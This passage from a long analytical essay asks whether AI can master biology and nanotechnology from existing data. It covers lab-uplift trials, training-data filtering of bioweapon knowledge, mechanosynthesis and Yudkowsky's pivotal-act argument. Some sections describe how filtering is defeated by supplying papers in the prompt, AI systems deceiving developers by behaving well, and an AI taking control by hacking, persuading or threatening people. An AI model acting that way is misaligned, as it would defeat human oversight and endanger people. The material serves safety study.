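Most of these figures come from the developers, and each team decides what counts as a hit. Binding to one spot is also a modest goal compared with building a machine whose parts must move and work together. Some teams have gone further and shown an effect in living cells, as NVIDIA did with a protein that blocks a signal involved in muscle wasting.

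### Where the cheap data came from

A design model can produce thousands of candidates overnight because other people spent decades on experiments. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 and now holds more than 200,000 structures. For most of them, somebody had to purify a protein, get it to crystallise and measure how the crystal scattered X-rays, and many proteins failed to crystallise. At a commonly used estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing 200,000 would cost $20 billion.

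Evolution provided more data, from trials that researchers didn't have to run. Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, which survived an enormous number of these trials. If two amino acids tend to change together across thousands of species, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold relied heavily on such patterns. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that it did only a small part of the work nanotechnology would need.

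Protein design is therefore a case of transfer from old experiments to new molecules of the same kind. The new molecules are closer to the old ones than a figure like 30 per cent suggests, because proteins with quite different sequences often fold into similar shapes, and the forces between neighbouring atoms are the same in all of them. People can also practise protein design, because a failed binder does nothing in a test tube. Chai Discovery could let five designs in six fail and still call the project a success. Developers can also add the failures to the next model's training data.

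### Novices at the bench

Language models learn biology from text instead of structures, and they do well on written tests. The leading models outscored experts on questions about planning and troubleshooting experiments. Governments and AI companies worry that such a model could guide an untrained person through dangerous laboratory work, but a high exam score is only indirect evidence that it could.

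Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and language models and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as the stand-in. They had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody told them which materials to use or how. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

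The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with language models completed them (5.2 per cent), as did five with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). A difference of one person is very weak evidence about which group had the better help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 per cent. With so few successes, their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

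They therefore pooled the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how few people had finished. It estimates that access to language models multiplies a novice's chance of completing a typical task of this type by 1.4 (95 per cent interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit is 85.5 per cent. For the central sequence as a whole, the estimated factor is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

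Given the interval, the chatbots of mid-2025 are unlikely to have made a typical novice three or more times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but they may have doubled the chance of success, had no effect, or slightly reduced it. At the top of the second interval, the internet group's success rate of 6.6 per cent would rise to about 16 per cent, so roughly five novices in six would still fail. This is less reassuring if many people try, since a single success might be enough to cause harm.

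The models look somewhat better when partial progress is counted. At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, more people had reached the step in the group with language models. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the early ones. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with language models and 55.3 per cent without. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance overall, but was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

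Errors in the models' advice may help explain why their exam scores did not carry over to the laboratory. In the transcripts, models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often named the wrong sequences and materials, mistakes an expert might have noticed. Novices with language models asked for their supplies sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells.

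The trial therefore tested more than the model alone. The model had to turn knowledge from its training text into answers, and a novice had to understand those answers and then carry them out by hand. A failure at any of these steps would look the same in the results, and a better model might fix only the first step.

The trial also used the models available from June to August 2025. GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks, and systems have improved a great deal since. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, and they mention specialised biology models that make fewer mistakes with sequences. In other respects, the work was easier than it would be outside the trial, because participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately rather than as one project.

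### Models advising experts

Results look different when trained scientists do the bench work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) reported that GPT-5 had made a standard procedure for copying DNA into cells 79 times as efficient. OpenAI ran the project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), GPT-5 suggested changes, human scientists carried them out and gave it the results, and it used those to propose new changes.

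Assembling DNA was one of the tasks on which language models failed to help the novices, but the scientists working with GPT-5 could carry out a suggestion correctly and recognise a bad one. GPT-5 also received measurements after every round, not just a pass or a failure. It learned on the target task from a modest number of attempts, and used knowledge from pretraining to choose which changes to try.

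The factor of 79 compares the new procedure with the standard one, not with what the same scientists would have found in the same time without GPT-5. The procedure is common and harmless, so it suits repeated trials. But few people may have tried to optimise it because it already works well enough, in which case large gains could be easy to find.

### The enzyme system and its disputed origin

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. People first noticed it as an odd repeating pattern in bacterial DNA, and Anthropic wanted to know whether AI agents could find more such oddities in public databases.

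About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They collected more than 200,000 genes for a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeats in the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria, beside the genes for one of these enzymes and an unknown protein. Anthropic named the system ART. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and confirmed that the repeats produce distinct short RNA molecules, according to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*. Nobody yet knows what ART does, so that headline is wrong to present it as a gene-editing tool already.

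The enzyme itself was already known. Anthropic claims that the wider system, including the repeats and the second protein, is new, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*. That claim is disputed. In an article published in the New York Times and as The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

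The Insider (2026), a Russian news site, gives more detail of Mestre's account. He says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic says its agents located by themselves. He had uploaded drafts of his thesis and a manuscript to Claude, and fears that Anthropic used them to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to those conversations.

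Anthropic says the agents found the pattern in public data. If so, the overlap could be innocent, because two groups that search the same data for the same type of oddity may well find the same one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that a team at Stanford independently described a comparable but distinct system. Mestre fears that the agents may have recognised something from their training, which would make the result weak evidence that AI can find what people have missed. Outsiders can't settle this without access to the training data. Anthropic could repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre uploaded his drafts, but he has worked with its models for three years, and a model that old might be too weak for the task.

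The agents made the finding by reading data from earlier experiments. They had to judge which patterns were unusual, which is a real scientific skill, and they covered in a day what would take an expert weeks or months. They did not have to work out what the system is for, which will take experiments because the function can't be determined from the DNA alone.

### Removing a subject from the training text

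Mestre's complaint depends on how much of a model's ability comes from particular documents in its training. Researchers can study this by removing a subject from the training text and seeing what the model can still do. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. They wanted to protect open models, whose weights anyone can download and retrain.

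They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical words, or 8.42 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. A less strict version, used only in the final stage, sent these documents to a small classifier that kept the harmless ones. The filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computation.

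O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test of related but harmless knowledge to measure what the models had lost. The test has four answers per question, so guessing should score 25 per cent, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 per cent. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together and must assign the correct answer a higher probability than each of the others. On that version, filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects and on common sense did not fall.

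More surprisingly, O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models still substantially resisted relearning when trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. When developers instead train a finished model to suppress what it knows, a few hundred steps of further training can usually bring the knowledge back. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles undid one of the best suppression methods but left the filtered models as ignorant as before. This fits the experiments with weak teachers and chat requests, where a little training had a large effect because the models already had the ability, whereas the filtered models had little knowledge to bring out.

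The protection failed when the information was in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models, which lacked the facts themselves, answered well when they could read the relevant summary. Adding a suppression method blocked this too, but every defence failed when the researchers both trained the models further and gave them the summaries. Companies that keep their weights private could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted customers access to a library of the missing material.

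Filtering training data seems to work better for removing knowledge than for removing behaviour. Other researchers removed rude and hateful text from training, and their models were no harder to prompt into producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a few documents, while producing offensive text requires no particular knowledge.

These results come from small models that answered quiz questions without reasoning at length. Such models could hardly have worked out advanced biology from first principles, whether or not their training data was filtered. The experiment therefore shows only that these models didn't recover the missing facts from related text, and what a much stronger model might infer remains unknown.

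### Inferring what the text leaves out

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested for that kind of inference by asking whether a model could learn a fact that no training document stated, by combining hints scattered over thousands of them. In their best-known task, they gave a city such as Paris a meaningless name, such as City 50337, and trained GPT-3.5 on its distances from other cities. One distance places the unknown city on a circle around the known one. A second usually leaves two possible points and a third leaves one, so the documents together identify Paris although none of them names it.

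After training, Treutlein and colleagues asked the model what City 50337 was, without giving it distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. It named the right city 56 per cent of the time, averaged over five cities. It could also pick out a typical food of the city's country, which takes a further inference. Every known city in the training data was at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not answer correctly by naming a nearby one.

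They tried four other tasks:

- In the coin task, the model saw individual flips and had to state how biased the coin was. Telling a 70 per cent coin from an 80 per cent one with reasonable confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models' stated probabilities were often wrong, but they leaned the right way in 22 of 24 trained copies of GPT-3.5.
- In the function task, the model saw single inputs and outputs of 19 unnamed functions. It could write down most of the simple ones, including some with unusual constants such as x + 883, and could run them backwards. It had trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition.
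- In the parity task, it had to recover hidden zeros and ones from the remainders of their sums, and gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent.
- In the mixture task, the outputs came from two functions at random and nothing in the text named either. The model did better than guessing at identifying the pair, but still did poorly.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where they were compared. GPT-3.5 mostly failed when it received up to 200 examples in its prompt instead of training on thousands, though it might have succeeded if allowed to reason step by step.

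The results worry people who hope to control what a model knows by filtering its training data, because a filter that removes documents about a subject may miss documents that only imply it. Treutlein and colleagues nevertheless thought that the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous from such hints. Each of their datasets contained thousands of hints, all in the same format, about a small set of hidden facts, whereas real hints are rare and scattered among billions of unrelated documents.

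The city task also calls for caution because GPT-3.5 already knew a great deal about Paris and only had to connect a new name to it. A model that had never read about Paris could have worked out the city's latitude and longitude from the distances, but not what people eat there. In the function task, the model comes closer to reconstructing something new, but x + 883 is a very simple function.

### Rebuilding a withheld subject

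If the permitted text contains the general principles and the withheld text only applies them, a strong model could probably work out the applications itself, so removing them would slow it down without stopping it. Models now write long chains of reasoning, which neither experiment allowed, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games from a few moves. The ignorance that O'Brien and colleagues produced in small models may therefore not last as long in large ones. They propose further work with larger models, and the most informative version would let a filtered model reason for days with access to the permitted literature.

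Other parts of a subject can't be deduced. Suppose that one of 1,000 similar versions of a protein is stable enough to use, and that theory can't be used to tell which one. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. If the permitted text doesn't contain them, they have to come from a measurement or a very accurate simulation. The protein designers have this problem even with the whole Protein Data Bank to learn from, so they still send 15 or 20 candidates to the laboratory. The novices' preference for videos suggests that much of what a skilled technician knows is not in the text either.

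How far inference can go thus depends on how cheaply someone can check it. Imagine a procedure that rests on ten inferences, each with the 56 per cent chance of being right that GPT-3.5 had with the cities. If they are independent and nobody tests any of them until the end, the procedure will be right with a probability of

0.56¹⁰ ≈ 0.003

If each inference can be tested separately and the model makes a fresh attempt whenever one is wrong, it will need about 18 tests on average (10/0.56), or more if it repeats its mistakes. Eighteen tests are easy to run in software and reasonable for a biology laboratory that works with harmless materials, but too many if a single wrong answer can cause an irreversible accident.

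## Designing nanotechnology

In *Nanosystems* (1992), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed gears, bearings, computers and factories made of stiff, diamond-like material in which every atom has a planned position. No laboratory can make these machines, although laboratories can make a new protein from a list of its amino acids. Drexler's factories would work by mechanosynthesis, which means pressing a reactive molecule against an exact spot so that a bond forms only there. In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift about and react wherever they collide.

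Softer molecular machines already exist. In cells, ribosomes follow genetic instructions to build proteins one amino acid at a time. Researchers fold long strands of DNA into chosen shapes and make DNA devices that walk along a track or open and close. The parts of these devices come together by drifting in water, so nobody has to place each atom, but the products are floppy compared with diamond. Designers of DNA machines also lack large databases of tested designs, and their simulation tools are not accurate enough to replace tests.

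### Building with single atoms

Chemists have long disagreed about whether Drexler's factories are possible. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued between 2001 and 2003 that they were not. He thought mechanical fingers made of atoms would be too thick to handle single atoms, and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that ribosomes already assemble molecules under programmed control.

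For years the case for mechanosynthesis rested mostly on calculation. The pseudonymous blogger titotal investigated the field in 2023 and found many simulations of diamond-building tools, but no experiment in which anyone had built diamond with them. The Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies has since claimed, in its preprint *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), to be the first to demonstrate adding and removing chosen atoms in three dimensions under positional control.

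CBN used an unusual type of scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary one holds a very sharp needle about a nanometre above a surface and maps the surface by measuring the small current across the gap. Its operators rarely know how the atoms at the needle's tip are arranged. CBN instead put tool molecules on the flat surface and the piece under construction on the probe. When the probe brings the piece to a tool, one kind of tool removes an atom from it, and another kind adds an atom or a small group. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026), a preprint from a month earlier, reports carbon structures made with the same technique and cites *Nanosystems*.

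These results weaken the claim that nobody can do chemistry by positioning, but they fall far short of a factory. A cube of diamond 100 nanometres across, roughly the size of a virus, contains about 176 million atoms. At one atom a minute, a microscope would take 335 years to build it. Drexler's factories would avoid this by using enormous numbers of tools at once, but somebody would have to build the first tools slowly.

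Simpler changes can be much faster. Chemistry World's *Atomic manipulation enters the mesoscale as 40,000 atoms repositioned in single crystal* (2026) describes researchers using an electron beam to create 40,000 defects at chosen places in one crystal. But a factory would have to build new objects rather than alter an existing crystal.

### What a simulator would have to calculate

To practise nanotechnology cheaply, an AI system would need a simulator of molecules. The program repeats a short cycle:

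1. Take the position of every atomic nucleus.
2. Calculate the lowest energy that the electrons can have around nuclei in those positions.
3. Find the force on each atom from how the energy would change if that atom moved slightly.
4. Move the atoms for about one femtosecond (a millionth of a nanosecond) and start again.

Electrons account for most of the computation. They repel one another, so an exact calculation must treat all of them together, and the computing time grows exponentially with their number. Chemists usually compromise with density functional theory, which works with the density of electrons at each point in space instead of following every electron. The program starts with a guessed density, calculates how electrons would behave in it, gets a new density and repeats this until the density stops changing. Nobody knows the exact formula for one part of the energy, so chemists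 approximate it.

| Method | Growth in cost with the number of atoms, N | Cost of ten times as many atoms |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learned model | N | 10 times |
| Density functional theory | N³ | 1,000 times |
| Coupled cluster, a more accurate standard method | N⁷ | 10,000,000 times |

With density functional theory, doubling the number of atoms makes a calculation take eight times as long. Suppose that calculating one arrangement of 100 atoms takes a minute. A diamond part 5 nanometres across has about 22,000 atoms, or 220 times as many, so one arrangement would take 220³ minutes, which is about 20 years. Simulating the part for a nanosecond would take a million such calculations.

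Machine-learned models avoid most of this computation. In 2025, Meta and its research partners released OMol25, a collection of more than 100 million density functional calculations on groups of up to 350 atoms. The calculations used about six billion hours of processor time, or 60 hours each on average. A neural network trained on them predicts the energy and forces directly from the positions of the atoms. Meta also trained a family of models called UMA on about half a billion structures from this and other collections. If such a model is 10,000 times as fast as a density functional calculation for 100 atoms, one step for the 22,000-atom part takes 1.3 seconds, and simulating a nanosecond takes 15 days.

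The networks learn the errors of density functional theory along with its answers. Even small errors matter in reactions, because the rate of a reaction is proportional to

e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy barrier that the atoms have to cross, T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 0.026 electronvolts, so an error of 0.1 electronvolts in the barrier changes the predicted rate nearly fiftyfold. Errors of that size are common in density functional theory. Suppose that a simulation predicts that a wanted reaction will happen 1,000 times as often as an unwanted one. If it puts the first barrier 0.1 electronvolts too low and the second 0.1 too high, the unwanted reaction will in fact be the more common.

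A network also makes its own errors on structures unlike those in its training data. OMol25 consists mainly of biological molecules, battery electrolytes and metal complexes, few of which resemble an unfinished diamond surface with a reactive molecule pressed against it. Many networks also ignore electrical forces between atoms more than about a nanometre apart. An AI system that searched millions of designs would tend to pick those that score well because of these errors, just as robot policies exploit flaws in their simulators.

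Rare failures are especially hard to simulate. If a joint breaks once a second on average, a simulation in femtosecond steps needs about 10¹⁵ steps to capture one break. Chemists have shortcuts for estimating how often rare events happen, but these work best when they already know roughly what kind of failure to look for.

### Thirty-seven molecules on copper

*Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (Narasimha, Telychko et al., 2025) describes an RL agent at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that learned to move individual molecules without a simulator. The agent used a scanning tunnelling microscope to arrange carbon monoxide molecules on copper at about 10 degrees above absolute zero. The right arrangement makes the electrons at the copper's surface behave like those in graphene, a single layer of carbon atoms.

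For each move, the microscope takes an image and a vision network finds the molecules in it. The needle goes to one molecule, comes down close to it and drags it towards its target. The agent chooses the voltage, the current and the speed of the drag. A second image shows where the molecule ended up, and the agent receives the reward

10 · (1 − d/d₀)

where d₀ is the distance to the target before the move and d the distance after it. A molecule that starts 4 nanometres away and ends 1 nanometre away earns 7.5 points, while one that slips to 6 nanometres costs the agent 5. If the molecule ends close enough to the target, which in one structure meant within 0.3 nanometres, the reward is 100. An episode lasts until the molecule arrives or the agent has made ten moves.

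The system started with much knowledge that the agent didn't have to discover. The researchers had trained the vision network on about 100 labelled images. Ordinary software matched molecules to targets and steered stuck molecules along the rows of copper atoms, where they move most easily. To train the agent, the researchers first moved molecules with the real microscope at random settings. Few of these moves succeeded, so they added moves from a narrower range of settings that experts preferred, with lower voltages and higher currents. They trained the agent on these records and on slightly altered copies, then used an early version because later ones seemed to fit the records too closely.

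The agent kept learning while it built, and its rewards rose for about 120 moves during the first structure. When the researchers changed the needle, they had to collect more practice moves and retrain the agent, which then chose higher speeds. Narasimha and colleagues think the new needle's properties explain this change in speed.

The agent did all this practice on the target task, so the experiment is an example of learning from few attempts rather than transfer from a proxy environment. The researchers could allow this because a failed move usually leaves a molecule in the wrong place, where the agent can try again. At worst, it damages the end of the needle, which an operator then has to restore. A simulator would have been a poor substitute because the outcome depends on the arrangement of atoms at the needle's end, which changes during use.

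It is hard to tell how much the agent discovered on its own. The researchers used random settings for 100 moves before switching to the trained agent, which eventually needed fewer moves per episode. They report no comparison with fixed settings chosen by an expert. In the first structure, the agent mostly chose low voltages and high currents, the same settings on which the experts had focused the extra practice.

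The largest structure contained 37 molecules, and measurements confirmed that its electrons behaved as intended. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026), which reproduces an account from the US Department of Energy, reports about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 24 per molecule. The article acknowledges that people had to repair the needle, although it opens by claiming that the system worked for more than 25 hours without a human operator.

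At about a minute per move, a million moves would take one microscope 694 days. At 100 seconds per move, the average for the whole run, they would take more than three years. Those moves would not amount to a million attempts at a machine, because the carbon monoxide molecules form a flat pattern and do not bond to one another, whereas a molecular gear needs strong new bonds in three dimensions. A single attempt at a gear might take thousands of moves.

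More complicated molecules would probably take longer still. An earlier agent needed about 2,250 attempts to learn to steer one molecule with the microscope's electric field (Ramsauer, Simpson and colleagues, *Autonomous Single-Molecule Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning*). Oliver Hofmann, who worked on that experiment, says in SciTechDaily's *AI Breakthrough in Nanotechnology Shatters Limits of Precision* (2025) that a person needs a few minutes to place a simple molecule. He expects the most interesting structures to need many thousands of complex molecules, and says chance affects how each one lands, however good the control is.

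### Whether a better thinker needs the experiments

People who expect AI to master nanotechnology expect it to reason its way to a working design with few experiments, rather than practise a million times, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The opposing view is that the necessary facts do not exist anywhere yet, so no amount of intelligence can deduce them.

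*Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence*, an essay published on an online forum in 2023, makes the second case. It concerns non-biological machines that copy themselves, and leaves open whether they are possible. The essay argues that designers would have to study how new parts behave, build prototypes and get detailed reports of how each one failed, all of which requires first-rate laboratories. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, but only because other people have already tested every chip on it. Nanotechnology has no comparable set of tested parts. Simulating a large machine exactly takes too much computation to make up for this, so engineers would have to rely on approximate models that they have checked by experiment.

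Yudkowsky replied with the example of protein folding, which critics had once told him even a superintelligence could not solve. In 2008 he had considered it the hardest step towards nanotechnology, and had claimed only that a superintelligence could predict the structures of proteins chosen to fold in an especially simple way. AlphaFold later predicted the structures of natural proteins, which is harder. He thinks a designer free to choose the easiest molecules should find the remaining steps easier than sceptics suppose.

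His point about choice is good, since a designer can avoid any reaction whose outcome is too hard to predict. But AlphaFold succeeded by learning a great deal from decades of measurements, so its success doesn't show that a system can do without them. Mechanosynthesis has no comparable body of data, and its first data date from the past few years.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, takes a position between the two in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He expects a new type of AI to go from seeming irrelevant to far surpassing people within two years. In his account, such a system's strength would be figuring out things it doesn't already know, much faster and more deeply than any person. He gives the example of a system that has never encountered cryptocurrency, spends a day reading about it and experimenting with the code, and ends up understanding it better than the leading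 experts.

Byrnes's example comes from a field where the text and code contain nearly everything a learner needs, but a system reading about mechanosynthesis for a day would soon run out of measurements to learn from. In a later discussion, a reader accepted that a system could learn as fast as Byrnes described, but expected any technology that could replace human industry to take at least a year of physical experiments. Byrnes answered that the system could take control without exotic nanotechnology, because it could hack computers and pay, persuade or threaten people. He may be right, but his answer does not address how long nanotechnology itself would take.

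### What existing data can settle

The two sides agree that experiments provide information and that better reasoners extract more of it. Their first disagreement is about how much of the information a designer needs can already be inferred from published results. One commenter on the 2023 essay pointed out that even the way water heats up depends on the interactions of a vast number of molecules, so a designer could test a simulation method against old measurements of this kind. The commenter added that density functional theory already gives fairly accurate results with a manageable amount of computation, and that a superintelligence might quickly find better methods that people would take decades to develop.

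Such tests can expose a bad method, but a method that passes them may still fail on other systems. It could reproduce the behaviour of water perfectly and still misjudge a reaction barrier on a diamond surface, because simulating water hardly tests the part of the method that determines such barriers. In another discussion, someone asked whether 10,000 of the best human engineers could design such machines if they had a billion years to think, and a sceptic replied that they absolutely could not without experiments. If better algorithms can make simulation accurate enough, the sceptic is wrong, because the engineers could then calculate what they could not measure. The exponential dependence on energy means the simulation must be very accurate, though accurate calculations on a few dozen atoms may be enough for a single reaction.

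In *Radical Abundance* (2013), Drexler notes that engineers find the strength of a grade of steel by pulling on a sample until it breaks, rather than by calculating it from the laws of physics. They can then use the result to design any number of bridges. The number of experiments needed to design a machine therefore depends on how many kinds of part it has and how many ways those parts interact, and much less on the number of atoms. If a designer could build everything from fifty kinds of well-measured joint, much as circuit designers use standard transistors, a few thousand experiments might be enough. Nobody knows whether a molecular factory could be built from so few kinds of joint, and closely packed parts may interfere with one another in ways that tests of separate parts do not reveal.

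### How errors combine

A second disagreement is about the errors that remain. Another commenter observed that AlphaFold still made mistakes, especially in long loops, and argued that such mistakes would compound in a design nobody tests until the end. For example, if a machine has 100 functions and the designer's prediction for each has an independent 0.9 probability of being right, the whole machine works with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000.

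Supporters of Yudkowsky's view answer that a good designer plans for this. A machine can contain several mechanisms for the same job, so that it works if any one of them does. With three independent mechanisms for each function, a function fails only if all three do, which happens one time in 1,000. The machine then works with probability

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

This is a large improvement, but all three mechanisms will fail together if they rely on a type of bond that the designer's simulator models incorrectly. A spare mechanism also must not interfere with the others when it breaks, which is harder to ensure in a machine where a single misplaced reactive atom can bond to its neighbours.

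Another reply is that people depend heavily on experiments because they reason badly, and that a mind that made fewer mistakes could go much further between tests. This is probably true of long calculations, where one slip can spoil everything that follows. But careful reasoning cannot correct a wrong barrier height that the reasoner has no way to check, so the reply applies only to errors in reasoning.

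### Experiments in parallel

Developing nanotechnology might not take long, even if it requires many experiments. If it took 10,000 experiments of two weeks each, and every experiment depended on the result of the one before, the programme would last 383 years. If designers could run the same experiments in ten rounds of 1,000, it would last 20 weeks. The programme's length depends far more on the number of rounds than on the number of experiments, and a better reasoner could reduce the number of rounds by working out in advance what to do after each possible result.

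Parallel work requires many instruments, though, and they do not always behave alike. A hundred microscopes could make a million one-minute moves in about a week, but the Oak Ridge agent had to retrain after a single change of needle, so it would need some practice with each of a hundred needles. An AI system would also need people or robots to run the laboratories, which makes a large programme hard to carry out unnoticed. According to the 2023 essay, this obstacle should shrink over several decades as factories and robots improve.

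The dispute has lasted so long partly because each side argues from general views about intelligence. Epoch AI's *the missing half of ai futurism debates* points to exploratory engineering as the closest existing work on such questions. An exploratory engineer sets out a detailed and plausible path to a future technology, as Drexler did in *Nanosystems*. To address this dispute, an engineer could mark every step that depends on an unmeasured fact and state how many rounds of experiments it would take to measure all of these facts.

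Researchers could also use CBN's microscope to test a model directly. They could have the model predict the result of each new reaction before running it, then count how often it was right about reactions unlike any it had seen. A designer could plan many steps between experiments if the model were right 99 times in 100, but if it were right only half the time, even a very good designer would have to test nearly every step.

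## What this means for pivotal acts

Nanotechnology matters to Yudkowsky because he expects somebody will have to use an AI roughly capable of developing it to prevent a catastrophe. In MIRI's edition of his list, he estimates that two years after one group becomes able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well. A careful group that builds a harmless system and stops there avoids causing the catastrophe itself but does not stop the other groups from causing it.

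### Why the act would have to be large

In point 5, Yudkowsky rejects the plan of building only weak systems. A sponge is very safe, he writes, but building one does not stop a competitor from destroying the world six months later. In point 6, he concludes that while only a few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a task large enough to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous AGI.

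He uses the example of burning all the world's GPUs to indicate roughly how much power a pivotal act requires, though he calls it a mild overestimate. He does not recommend it, because nanomachines would have to hunt for the chips in a complicated, open environment, making it needlessly hard to ensure that they behave well. Every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public is willing to consider, so he chose one he could truthfully say he doesn't advocate. He also tests AI safety proposals by asking whether they would work on a system that could shut down all the GPUs. Many fail, he says, because the system is either too weak for the task or too powerful to be easy to align.

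In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that no weak pivotal act exists. Such an act would have to be easy enough for a system that is safe because it is weak, powerful enough to stop all other developers, and impossible for people to carry out today. He sees no reason why anything should meet all three conditions. For example, having GPT-4 post well-argued comments on social media would be safe, but it wouldn't stop other developers. If people can't work out how to stop their competitors, they will have to rely on a system that thinks of things they can't.

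Power can come from numbers as well as cleverness, though this argument focuses mainly on cleverness. A hundred thousand copies of a system no cleverer than a good programmer could do work that no company could hire enough people to do, and people could check samples of it. The copies might repair most of the known flaws in the world's software, which would make it harder for a dangerous AI to spread. This is only a partial counterexample to the argument, because it wouldn't stop a rival from training a dangerous AI. Large numbers can also make weak systems dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents pooled their discoveries to break into Hugging Face.

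### The dilemma

The second half of point 11 turns from skill to conduct, meaning whether the system does what its developers want. An AI can perform a pivotal act only if its skill carries far beyond cheap, safe training. Its good conduct then has to carry equally far, because developers trained both in the same conditions.

Developers cannot train a system's conduct on the pivotal act itself. As Yudkowsky explains in point 10, that would mean letting a dangerous system act, seeing whether it killed or deceived anyone, and correcting it afterwards. He also expects some faults to appear only at high levels of ability, including behaving well in order to deceive the developers. If that fault appears about midway through the sequence of such problems, he reasons, about half of them will first appear after it, when developers can no longer trust what they see.

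He would accept an AI that performed the act with less than a 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, so the dilemma doesn't depend on demanding perfect values or a mathematical proof of safety.

Even without deception, tests can only establish so much. If a system misbehaves in a share p of cases, it will pass n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably possible:

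p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03 per cent. At that rate, a system that makes a million decisions during a project would fail about 300 times. Whether those failures matter depends on how many of them people could undo. This estimate assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the system will meet. A test that contains no opportunity to seize power provides no direct evidence about what the system would do if it had one.

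### Doing the act with narrower skills

Yudkowsky's first alternative assumes that a system needs the whole skill before the work begins, but Christiano expects large projects to combine skills learned on small tasks. A system can also learn during the project, as the Oak Ridge agent did while arranging molecules and GPT-6 Astra did in unfamiliar games.

Most of the work for a pivotal act would be preparation, such as designing machines and testing parts, and developers could do much of this in private with many failed attempts. The last stage is different because other people would resist it. Suppose the act requires disabling 1,000 data centres, and practice has raised the chance of success at each to 99.9 per cent. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of disabling them all is

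0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Dividing up the work would also make it easier to ensure that the systems behave well, because each would stay close to what it had practised and people could inspect its output before passing it on. But people or an AI would still have to plan the whole project. If people plan it, the act can't be much beyond what they could conceive of, which is Yudkowsky's objection in point 7. If an AI plans it, its skill has to generalise far beyond its training, and its good conduct has to generalise equally far. Dividing a project into small tasks therefore avoids the problem only if people can plan it well enough and lack only the workforce to carry it out.

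### One leap or many steps

In his list of disagreements, Christiano disputes the other half of the dilemma. He argues that developers will keep training their systems as these become more capable, so good conduct only has to survive a series of smaller changes, with new training data at each stage, rather than one large jump from weak systems to dangerous ones. As with the short hops he discussed with Ngo, this helps only if someone can detect a fault before the next step.

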